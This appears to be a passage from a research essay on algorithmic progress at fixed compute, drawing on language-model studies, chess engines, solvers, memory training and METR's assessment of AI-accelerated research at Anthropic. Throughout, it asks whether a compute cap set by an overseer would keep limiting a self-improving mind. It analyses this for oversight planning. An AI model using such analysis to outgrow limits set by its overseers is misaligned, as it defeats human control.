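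Other evidence suggests that scale matters even more than the experiments indicate. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points out that Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of 2. One other study estimates the gain at a factor of 7 with 10^22 FLOP, and another estimates it at 20 with 10^20 FLOP. Both find that the gain grows with compute, though they disagree about its size. The benefit of some other improvements shrinks as compute grows. One study of data filtering found that removing poor text helps at small budgets but does harm at large ones, where a model does better with all the available data.

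None of these experiments covers reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, receives feedback and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Developers credit it with much of the recent progress. Forethought suspects that it also depends on scale, because a model has to solve some problems by itself before training can reinforce its successes, but nobody has published a curve showing how the gains from reinforcement learning change with compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to models that reason at length improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, although it also made those models much more expensive to run.

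### A contest at fixed size and with fixed data

The LSTM comparison depends on one major invention. The NanoGPT speedrun better shows what people can achieve by refining an existing design. Since 2024, programmers in this contest have competed to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. They may change the architecture and training procedure, but the model can use only about 124 million parameters per token and the training text stays the same. Each new record comes with its code and training logs.

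Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), used these logs to separate the time saved by performing fewer operations from the time saved by using the chips better to perform the same operations faster. With help from AI models, Gundlach estimated the number of operations behind each record. Faster execution contributed a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole contest, and nearly all the rest came from fewer operations. A cap on FLOP would therefore have permitted almost all of this progress.

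The starting program already used the chips efficiently, which may be why there was so little left to gain from using them better. To estimate the gain over the five years before the contest, Gundlach compares the cost of training the largest GPT-2 model in 2019 with the cost of reproducing it in 2024. After accounting for cheaper hardware and fewer operations, better use of the chips explains a remaining cost reduction of a little over a factor of 2. The original costs are uncertain enough that the true factor could be close to 1.

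By 2026, the number of operations needed had fallen about 30-fold. Gundlach spreads this over seven years, because the starting model used methods from 2019, and gets a gain of about 1.6-fold a year. The contestants made the whole improvement in about two years, but they could borrow ideas that others had published since 2019, so their pace doesn't show how fast new methods appear. A capped mind that starts with old methods and has access to a library would be in a similar position, and might catch up much faster than 1.6-fold a year suggests.

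The yearly figure is close to the 1.58-fold that Gundlach derived from the first version of the LSTM study for a budget of 10^18 FLOP. Gundlach acknowledges that this agreement is weaker support than it looks. Most of the gain in the LSTM study came from replacing LSTMs, whereas the speedrun began with a Transformer. For 2019 to 2023, the only years that both cover, the LSTM study's results imply a 2.85-fold gain and the speedrun's average rate implies a 6.77-fold gain. The LSTM study may have missed some innovations, and some of the speedrun's savings may come from tricks that work only in the contest. The speedrun's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of them are unlikely to work in larger models. But the methods gave similar savings in a version with 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times the usual size.

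The record time also excludes the many trial runs that contestants make first. A mind with a cap on total computation would have to fit those runs into the same budget.

Better use of data adds to the contest's gains. Andrej Karpathy, the programmer whose code served as the contest's baseline, matched the smallest GPT-2 model on a test of everyday reasoning with less than 10 billion tokens of newer, filtered text. The original model probably used about 100 billion. With this tenfold saving, the total gain is about 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year. Gundlach thinks only a factor of 2 to 4 came from the quality of the text. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, and a larger collection would have avoided much of that waste.

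Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared two sources of progress: better training recipes and better text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building and training a model and a published collection of text. They trained models from scratch on combinations of the two, with budgets of up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest budget, the newest text gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain.

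Changing both together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That is about a third of the 44-fold predicted by multiplying the two separate gains. Changing the recipes alone gave 1.24-fold a year, close to the 26% a year from the Nanochat comparison. The recipes-only figure is the better guide for a mind that receives no text from outside.

These figures are probably too low. Patel and Han tuned little besides the learning rate, and their tests did not include difficult mathematics or programming, where specially prepared text might help most. They also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they prevented failures that appear only in large models, which made enormous training runs possible. Those improvements hardly show up at 10^19 FLOP. But a mind whose cap rules out enormous runs would gain little from them, so the low figure may be about right for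 it.

### Ten years at different rates

A rate of 1.6-fold a year compounds to about 110-fold over a decade, while 3-fold a year compounds to about 59,000-fold. The table assumes each rate stays constant.

| What the yearly rate covers | Gain per year | Gain after ten years | Time to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New recipes only, at 10^19 FLOP | 1.24 | about 9 | 10.7 years |
| New recipes and new text, at 10^19 FLOP | 1.57 | about 91 | 5.1 years |
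| Speedrun, with size and data fixed | 1.6 | about 110 | 4.9 years |
| Speedrun, with data gains included | 2.2 | about 2,700 | 2.9 years |
| Published models, rounded | 3 | about 59,000 | 2.1 years |

On the earlier reference curve, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds ten points, so a 110-fold gain adds about 20 points and a 59,000-fold gain about 48. Forethought concludes that a hard limit on the size of training runs would work better than people assumed when they expected algorithmic gains of 3-fold a year. It cites a proposed international agreement that uses the 3-fold figure to justify restricting algorithmic research as well as compute.

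But a mind with a 110-fold gain could still do a year's work in a little over three days. If an overseer set a cap and left it unchanged for ten years, even the speedrun's rate would make the cap useless as a limit on ability. At the lowest rate in the table, the mind's effective compute would take about a decade to grow tenfold.

No one knows whether any of these rates would last that long. Gundlach expects the speedrun to reach a limit eventually, as other narrow contests have. But he thinks several more factors of ten are possible first, especially if contestants are allowed to change the architecture more radically. Records have recently been falling faster.

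### How often developers measure progress

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that scale dependence may matter less than these comparisons suggest. He asks whether AI research could accelerate itself on fixed hardware, so he needs to know how fast algorithms improve when compute stays constant. The overseer of a capped mind needs to know the same thing. Davidson agrees that growing compute budgets inflate the usual estimates, but argues that the size of the error depends on how much compute grew between the two versions being compared.

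He illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. From the scaling curve for its 2025 methods, the company estimates that those methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so it records a gain of about 3.3. Some of this gain may come only from the larger budget. To remove that part, the company would train a smaller model with its 2026 methods and the old budget of 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this smaller model, the gain at fixed compute would be 2.5.

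A fall from 3.3 to 2.5 is much smaller than the fall from 3,360 to 20 in the LSTM study. That study compares every later method with the LSTM, so the Transformer's measured advantage keeps growing as budgets grow. A company that compares each version with the previous one counts the switch to the Transformer only once. After that, both versions use the Transformer, so its growing advantage cancels out.

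Davidson guesses that companies make such comparisons every few months, which would reduce the error further. Suppose a new method's gain depends on scale as strongly as the Transformer's measured gain did, and training budgets grow 4.1-fold a year. Comparisons made a year apart would overstate the new method's gain at the old budget by about 73%, and comparisons made three months apart would overstate it by about 15%.

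This is a good reason not to cut a company's own recent figures as drastically as the LSTM study cuts the historical total. It does not apply to the 22,000-fold figure, which spans many years of growing budgets. Small corrections also compound, so if the gap between 3.3 and 2.5 recurred every year, the gain after ten years would be about 9,500-fold instead of 170,000-fold. Davidson's numbers are illustrative, and his account of what companies measure is partly a guess.

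Even if progress is measured correctly, it is unclear whether a mind with a fixed budget could find the next improvement, because methods that depend on scale can look unpromising in small trials. Josephson reports Davidson's earlier objection that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that what leading laboratories now call a small experiment may use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, which is more than enough to reveal many effects that a university group would miss.

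Forethought adds that the past may be a poor guide in either direction. If larger budgets make new kinds of improvement possible, a mind with a very high cap might find many that nobody could have tested before. Researchers have already searched much of what is available under a low cap, although the speedrun shows that some improvements remained.

Companies could settle much of the dispute about measurement by publishing the comparison that Davidson describes. It requires the scaling curve for last year's methods and the performance of this year's methods at last year's budget. Results at several budgets would show whether the gain rises with compute, and separate results for old and new training text would show how much of the gain came from the new text. Tadepalli also asks for better data on the leading models, because the rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty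 in his forecasts.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote on 4 December that the company had trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP each, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*, 2026). He credited better algorithms with a large part of their recent improvement. Anthropic has not published how much each technique contributed.

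On the same day, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) charted the loss of Anthropic's models over time. Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 scaling rule, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. OpenAI had published a similar chart the month before. Both show the loss falling, but they plot it against the date, so readers cannot tell how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from larger budgets. Neither chart covers reinforcement learning. To measure the gain at fixed compute, outsiders would need the training compute behind each point and at least one model trained with new methods on an old budget.

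## Evidence from chess programs, solvers and trained human memory

Programmers were getting more out of fixed hardware long before anyone trained a language model. Chess programs and mathematical solvers are good test cases because researchers can run a program from one decade on a computer from another, which separates the effect of better software from that of faster machines. People are a looser comparison, but practice can greatly improve a student's performance without a faster brain, and psychologists have measured how far the improvement spreads to other tasks.

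### Chess programs on old and new computers

Chess federations rate players on the Elo scale, which converts a difference in rating into an expected score. A player rated x points above an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−x/400)) of the available game points, which is about 76% for a 200-point lead and about 91% for a 400-point lead. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, was rated about 2,850 when IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat him in 1997. Deep Blue used 480 chips that IBM had built specially for chess.

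*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a LessWrong post by hippke, tested how well a modern chess program would play on older hardware. hippke ran 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, one of the strongest programs of conventional design, and slower versions of itself, with some older programs for calibration. To imitate a slower computer, hippke reduced the number of positions Stockfish could examine. Under tournament conditions, Stockfish rated about 3,400 at modern speed and about 3,000 at the speed of a 1997 desktop. hippke estimated that it would have matched Kasparov on a 1994 desktop processor.

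A rerun the next year, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, used direct measurements of how fast Stockfish runs on old processors. Its revised estimate is that Stockfish would play at Kasparov's level on 1997 hardware, which hippke thinks is closer to the truth. Ordinary desktop programs reached that level only in about 2006, so better software was worth roughly ten years of hardware progress.

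The rerun also gives a reference curve for Stockfish 8. Starting from 17.5 million positions per move, the first halving of computation lowered its rating by 14 points and the twelfth lowered it by 335. By these figures, the program could lose more than 99% of its computation and still play as well as Kasparov. A fourfold gain in efficiency would add 34 points at the top of the curve and 536 at the bottom. But fourfold gains may be harder to find at the bottom. In the first test, Stockfish's advantage over contemporary programs shrank on computers from the 1980s, and hippke guesses that future programs will not extend that advantage beyond a factor of a thousand.

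Newer chess programs save most of their computation by skipping positions. A typical position offers 30 to 40 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead (counting both sides) by brute force means examining about 35^10 positions, almost 3 × 10^15. Alpha-beta search drops a move as soon as one good reply proves it worse than a move already found. *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, by Regan, explains that this cuts the effective number of choices at each step to about 6, which leaves 60 million positions. Later programs also spend less effort on moves that looked poor in earlier rounds of the search, which brings the effective number of choices below 2 and the total to about a thousand positions. These shortcuts can delay a program in finding a subtle winning move, but they seldom make it lose a game. Regan cites a match in which a program on a smartphone decisively beat one that was ten years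 older and ran on hardware fifty times faster.

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke ran the test in reverse. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. That is an efficiency gain of about 1.5-fold a year, close to the 1.6-fold that Gundlach got by spreading the NanoGPT speedrun's savings over seven years. Over the same years as the Stockfish comparison, good desktop processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. Giving the old version that eightfold speedup closed 30 to 50% of the rating gap, depending on which set of ratings was used.

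Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, gained much less from new hardware. On a modern server it played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, drew 18 and lost the rest. Running 200 times faster raised Rebel's rating from 2,415 to about 2,690, which is less than a quarter of the 1,215-point gap between the two programs when each ran on hardware from its own time.

This comparison also shows how much a compute-equivalent gain can depend on scale. When hippke slowed Stockfish 13 until it was equal to Rebel, Stockfish needed about an 800th of Rebel's time per move. To match Stockfish at full speed, Rebel would need far more than 800 times its computation. The 200-fold increase was worth about 36 points per doubling. Even if that rate held, and hippke's curves suggest it would fall, Rebel would need another 26 doublings, or roughly 70 million times as much computation, to close the remaining 941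 points.

All of these tests somewhat overstate what old hardware could do. In the first one, hippke gave every simulated computer the same amount of memory, which was more than real machines of the 1990s had. This hardly matters for conventional chess programs. Changing the size of the working memory moves their rating by a few points, and even a 140-terabyte library with perfect play for every position of up to seven pieces adds only about 50 points. Programs that judge positions with a neural network are more sensitive to memory limits. Old 32-bit processors can use at most 4 gigabytes, so a large network would not run on them. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a simulated 1990s desktop.

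The tests did not count work done on other machines, which is a bigger problem for anyone drawing lessons about a capped mind. Training a network takes orders of magnitude more computation than running it, and developers do it on modern computers. Stockfish has included a network since version 12, so part of the gain in Stockfish 13 came from this uncounted computation. Stockfish 8 has no network, but its developers would typically play thousands of fast games to check each change. A capped mind that had to invent the program itself would also have to fit the test games into its compute budget.

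### Solvers

A linear program is a problem of finding the best value of a weighted sum, such as the lowest total cost, while keeping other weighted sums within set limits. An integer program also requires some of the quantities to be whole numbers, such as the number of nurses on a shift, which makes the problem much harder. Companies have sold software for solving both kinds since the 1980s.

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, ran the best solvers from the start and end of that period on the same computer. They measured hardware progress separately, by running the same old code on an old and a new processor. The new processor was about 20 times faster, with a range of 7 to 47 depending on the problem and on how busy the processor was. Better software made linear programs about 9 times faster to solve and integer programs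 about 50 times faster, or 12% and 22% a year. Together, hardware and software made linear programs about 180 times faster to solve and integer programs about 1,000 times faster.

The factors of 9 and 50 cover only problems that the old solvers could finish. In the newest collection of integer programs, 149 of 240 problems could not be solved by any old solver, even in a full day on the modern computer. The new solvers typically needed less than two minutes for them. Koch and colleagues show that including unsolved problems can make the average speed-up misleading. If they had counted each unsolved problem as finished exactly at the time limit, the speed-up would have been 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a one-day limit.

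More computation would not have helped the old solvers much. Allowing them 24 hours per problem instead of 2 added only 14 solutions in the whole study. A hardware limit meant to keep difficult integer programs out of reach would have worked for years and then failed because of a software update.

Some of the measured gain would disappear under a stricter limit on computation. The new solvers could spread their work over eight processor cores, which saves time but not operations, while the old ones mostly used one. Developers had also tuned the newer solvers on some of the test problems. The largest problems also needed a lot of memory. One linear program published in 2008 needed about 256 gigabytes, which few computers had. An engineer solved it the next year by keeping part of the data outside main memory, but the calculation took 139 days. A memory limit may therefore slow a mind greatly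 without preventing it from solving a problem.

Other studies of integer programming report faster progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that speed doubled every 13 months over 21 years on 1,892 problems, with hardware held fixed. That is about 1.9-fold a year, compared with the 1.2-fold a year reported by Koch and colleagues. The studies differ in period, problems and treatment of unfinished runs, so the gap is weak evidence of whether progress has slowed. New companies have also caught up quickly. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* reports that some solvers launched since 2019 already rank among the best on standard tests.

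Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran three old and three new SAT solvers on both a computer from 1999 and one from 2019. A SAT solver looks for true or false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory per problem. The table gives the average number of problems solved, out of 200.

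| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996 to 2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016 to 2019 | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old computer narrowly beat old software on the new one. Switching to the new software raised the number of problems solved by 41 on the old computer and by 111 on the new one, so better methods again helped more on the more powerful hardware. Individual solvers varied widely. The winner of a 2019 competition solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, fewer than either of its modern rivals, perhaps because its developers had tuned it for modern processors. A mind with little computing power might likewise do better with a different method from the one that works best with more.

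### Most algorithms improve rarely

Researchers have studied chess and solvers closely partly because progress there was steady and easy to measure. In 2010 a council of scientific advisers to the US president wrote that gains from better algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors in many areas, but its evidence came from linear programming alone. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) covered more areas and found that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware.

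In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) collected 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 papers. Each family contains the known methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new method as an improvement only if it lowered the rate at which the worst-case number of steps grows with the size of the problem. About half the families had improved little or not at all, but 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because the number of steps grew exponentially in an earlier method but not in a later one.

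The gains were larger for larger problems. With a thousand data items, 18% of families had improved faster than hardware, compared with 30% with a million items and 43% with a billion. The median family improved by 6%, 15% and 28% a year at these sizes. For finding a point's nearest neighbour, the total gain was 15-fold with a hundred points and about 4 million-fold with a hundred million.

Improvements also came in jumps. The average algorithm family improved fewer than two times after its first method, and some families cannot improve further because their best method is provably optimal. Ten years without progress on a task would give an overseer only weak grounds for expecting none in the eleventh.

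Sherry and Thompson's method leaves out much of what a mind might improve. They considered only exact methods, which guarantee the right answer, and excluded approximations. They also counted steps in the worst case, which misses gains on ordinary problems. Koch and colleagues report that linear programming solvers became nine times faster over twenty years with little theoretical progress. So the half of the algorithm families that showed no improvement by Sherry and Thompson's measure may include some that improved considerably in practice.

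### One student's memory for digits

To measure digit span, psychologists read out digits at one per second and ask people to repeat them in order. Most people manage about seven, and researchers long treated this as a basic limit on human thought. In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), Ericsson, Chase and Faloon reported that one student, Steve Faloon himself, had gone from 7 digits to 79 after more than 230 hours of practice. In the Nautilus article *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, Ericsson recalls that Faloon was about as typical an undergraduate as they could have hoped to find.

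Faloon, a long-distance runner, learned to turn groups of digits into running times. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) describes three parts to the skill. He linked the digits to things he already knew, kept their order in a separate structure he had memorised beforehand, and became faster at storing and retrieving them. He eventually reached 82 digits. His span for letters remained at seven throughout, so his short-term memory does not seem to have grown.

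A brain is only loosely fixed hardware, since learning changes its connections, and nobody measured how much computation Faloon's brain performed. He resembles a program that keeps its speed and its small working memory but makes better use of long-term storage. In *Superior Self-Paced Memorization of Digits in Spite of a Normal Digit Span*, Hu, Ericsson and colleagues also found an ordinary digit span in a man who had memorised 67,890 decimals of pi.

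Other people can learn the method. Chase and Ericsson taught it to a second runner, who reached 68 digits in 286 sessions. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes two young adults with average memories who learned to code digits as historical dates or as nouns. After 86 sessions, one of them could recall 90 digits read at one per second, although the researchers had chosen digits that fitted the dates this person knew.

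Chess masters have a similar advantage in their own field. After seeing a position for five or ten seconds, a master can reproduce it almost perfectly, while a novice remembers three or four pieces. When experimenters place the pieces at random, masters and novices do equally badly. Chase and Ericsson also describe an experiment with go and gomoku, which use the same board and stones. Players saw the same arrangement twice, the second time rotated and with the colours swapped so that they would not recognise it. They remembered almost twice as many of the stones that mattered in the game they believed they were looking at.

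### Whether training carries over

Faloon's code worked only for numbers, so it could not have helped him recall letters. Practice without such a code might help with other material. Norris, Hall and Gathercole (2019), in *Can short-term memory be trained?*, divided 80 adults into four groups of 20, one of which practised recalling digits shown on a screen. After 20 sessions, that group had improved by 18%. But its members were not clearly better at recalling letters, or even spoken digits, than a group that had practised remembering sequences of locations. The results for both tasks were inconclusive, and a study this small could have missed a modest benefit.

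Another group practised judging whether one marked square in a crowded display had changed colour. Their estimated capacity rose by 51%, and they also got better at spotting a change in the direction of a line. Norris and colleagues suggest that training can only tune how adults repeat digits, because they already have a well-practised routine for it, whereas spotting changes in a brief display is unfamiliar, so people must build a new routine, which they can then use on any task of the same form. The participants may also simply have learned how the displays were laid out.

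Benefits for reasoning are harder to find. Norris and colleagues summarise more than a decade of research on training working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. People reliably improve on tasks that resemble the training, but seldom on reasoning, learning or attention. *Is the Link from Working Memory to Analogy Causal?* reports that the trained group's digit span rose from 8.1 to 8.6, but they got no better at solving analogies. An untrained group's span rose almost as much, from 7.7 to 8.1.

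On the other side, *How to build better memory training games* cites studies in which similar training improved reading comprehension and abstract reasoning. Such findings depend heavily on the comparison group. People who do no training are a poor comparison group, because taking part in any programme can raise scores. In one study that Norris and colleagues describe, practice at memory span improved recall of words, but practice at visual search improved it just as much.

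### How far a narrow gain can spread

None of these cases shows a mind becoming generally more capable on the same hardware. Chess programs and solvers have no general ability to measure, and most of the memory studies that looked for a general benefit did not find one. The large gains all came in tasks with clear rules and a definite score. Language models are different because one network handles every task, and a better design or training method can raise its scores on many tests at once.

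How far an improvement spreads seems to depend on how many tasks use the improved procedure. Faloon's use of running times helped him remember digits and nothing else. Planners can write nurses' rosters, school timetables and the operation of power grids as integer programs, so a better solver helps with all of them, though unevenly. Koch and colleagues report that each new idea now speeds up a smaller share of problems. If a mind improved how it learns, the benefit could reach everything it learned afterwards, but neither the software comparisons nor the memory experiments tested such a change.

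A mind could also become broadly capable by collecting narrow skills. If each skill took 230 hours, as Faloon's did, someone who practised for 40 hours a week could acquire about nine in a year, or ninety in a decade. A digital person limited to human speed would have the same hours, but might not need most of them if others could supply finished skills as software, as Stockfish's developers do.

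## Evidence on self-improvement paid for from a fixed budget

A mind with capped compute that gets no finished skills from others has to find its own improvements. It must think of possible changes, test them and discard most of them, and it cannot use the same operations for other work. The search is worthwhile only if the improvements save more computation than the search used. To keep improving, the mind must also have enough computation to find the next improvement, which is usually harder.

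### What a discovery costs

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much computation it took to develop 36 innovations in pretraining, the main stage of a language model's training. The developers of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, used all 36. For each innovation, Barnett added up the computation behind the experiments reported in the original paper.

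The experiments behind many algorithmic improvements used little compute. Those for the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, and those for the AdamW optimizer took less than half as much. A mind capped at 10^17 FLOP/s could perform 4 × 10^19 operations in under seven minutes, or somewhat longer in practice, because chips seldom run at full speed.

Nine of the 36 discoveries took a negligible number of operations. Most were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so the researchers did not have to train a whole model to find out whether the results were as good. But some of the nine needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training over many chips, needed hardware capable of about 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s. A limit on the rate of computation can therefore block a discovery, even one that takes few operations in total.

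Barnett worked out how many of the innovations various compute caps would have blocked. With only eight H100 chips, which together perform about 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s, researchers could have developed about half. Limiting each innovation to the amount of computation used to train GPT-2 gave a similar result. Researchers under such caps might have developed more than half, since they could have run their hardware for longer or designed smaller experiments.

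These figures are too optimistic for a mind working alone, though. They leave out failed experiments, the earlier research that each innovation built on, and most of the later work to confirm that it helped larger models. Barnett also compares each innovation with the cap separately. Many teams, each with its own hardware, produced the 36 innovations, whereas a single mind would have to fit all of them, and its failures, within one compute budget.

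Discoveries have also used more computation over time. Excluding innovations that needed a negligible amount, the operations used to develop each one grew by a factor of 2.53 a year. If that continued until 2028, a typical innovation would take about 10^24 FLOP. A mind capped at 10^17 FLOP/s that devoted a fifth of its compute to research would need about 19 months for one such innovation, although the same share would be enough to run the Transformer's experiments more than 15,000 times in a year. Part of the growth probably reflects researchers' access to more chips, so it may overstate how much computation new ideas require.

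### AI systems that improve AI software

People devised the improvements in all these cases. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is an early example of AI doing part of this work. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the model then makes further changes to the best ones. AlphaEvolve sped up one kernel (a small program that carries out a frequent calculation on the chips) by 23%, which cut the total training time of Google's Gemini models by about 1%. *Self-Improvement and Recursive Enhancement*, an online overview, mistakenly gives the 23% figure for training as a whole.

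People chose the problem and supplied the test. A search like this saves more computing time than it uses within one training run only if it takes less than 1% of that run's computing time. Like FlashAttention, the new kernel saves time but doesn't reduce the number of operations, so it would not help a mind under a strict cap on FLOP.

A much broader case is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. It examined how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the development of their successors. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI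 use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

The main measurement used an index that combines scores from many tests. Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the nineteen months before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the figure was 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. Overall, METR judges that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving at about twice the earlier rate, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

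According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also found nothing that would obviously prevent further acceleration, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

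To double the overall pace, AI must have sped up the researchers' own work by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through better software and more training compute. If each had supplied half of the earlier progress, software would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold acceleration in software takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra guesses that the figure is now about ten, because the easiest improvements have already been made. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

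The amount of code Anthropic produces provides weaker evidence. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that AI coding tools have more than doubled each researcher's effective output, assuming that a line of the new code is worth as much as a line of the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

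Anthropic's acceleration did not happen on fixed hardware. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. Allowing for that extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI multiplies labour by ten and compute also grows tenfold, progress becomes ten times as fast. If compute stays fixed, as it would for a capped mind, progress becomes only about 3.5 times as fast.

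Another explanation is that Anthropic may have caught up with its rivals by adopting a method they already used, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models had a single speedup of about the same size, but only in late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's acceleration. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI assistance probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. But its reasons for attributing the present pace to AI are redacted, so the public evidence is not enough to decide between the explanations.

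Anthropic's human researchers also continued to work alongside the models. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents did research by themselves. Its organisers took research questions from unpublished papers submitted to a 2026 conference. The agents had to design experiments, run them and interpret the results without seeing the papers, and human researchers then graded their work. The agents coped with the engineering, but they chose poor hypotheses and kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed.

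This suggests that the help METR measured may depend on people choosing what to try. This dependence would matter less for a digital person with a human researcher's judgement, such as an emulation of a good scientist, than for current AI models.

### Why one is the threshold

A mind that does all its own research can do more of it each day as its software becomes more efficient, but improvements also become harder to find. Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

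Let S be the efficiency of the mind's software and E its cumulative research effort. S is then proportional to E^r. On fixed hardware, the mind adds to E at a rate proportional to S.

Progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. If r is 1, doubling S requires doubling E, so each doubling takes twice as much new research as the one before. The mind also works twice as fast after each doubling, so every doubling takes the same time. If r is 0.5, doubling S requires quadrupling E. Each doubling then takes four times as much research as the last, and a mind working twice as fast needs twice as long to do it. If r is 2, each doubling takes only about 1.4 times as much research as the last, so the mind finishes it in about 70% of the time.

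Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, gives a general rule that each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the previous one, where p is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's effort. The table applies this rule to four estimates of r, assuming that the first doubling takes a year, that no effort is duplicated (p = 1), and that r stays constant.

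| Field behind the estimate | r | Range | Time for ten doublings, about 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | about 21 years |
| Efficiency of running language models, mainly | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | about 8 years |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | about 6 years |
| Language models, another estimate | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | about 3.5 years |

The second row is Tadepalli's own estimate, from the October 2026 paper that put efficiency growth at about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew by about 2.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio is 1.07. Efficiency therefore rises about 2.1-fold with each doubling of cumulative research, slightly more than the twofold rise needed for steady progress. Ten doublings would take about 3,600 years at the bottom of his range and about three years at the top.

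Tadepalli argues that efficiency alone is not enough while people still have to do some of the research. Making an AI cheaper to run does not help with tasks it cannot do, and those tasks eventually limit overall progress. So he calculates a second figure, the capability returns, which measure how quickly AI takes over the tasks that only people can do.

This calculation starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli counts only the 46% of this growth that he attributes to better software, because a feedback loop on fixed hardware could rely on nothing else. He estimates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that remained for people. The resulting estimate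 of capability returns is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), much further above the threshold than the estimate of efficiency returns.

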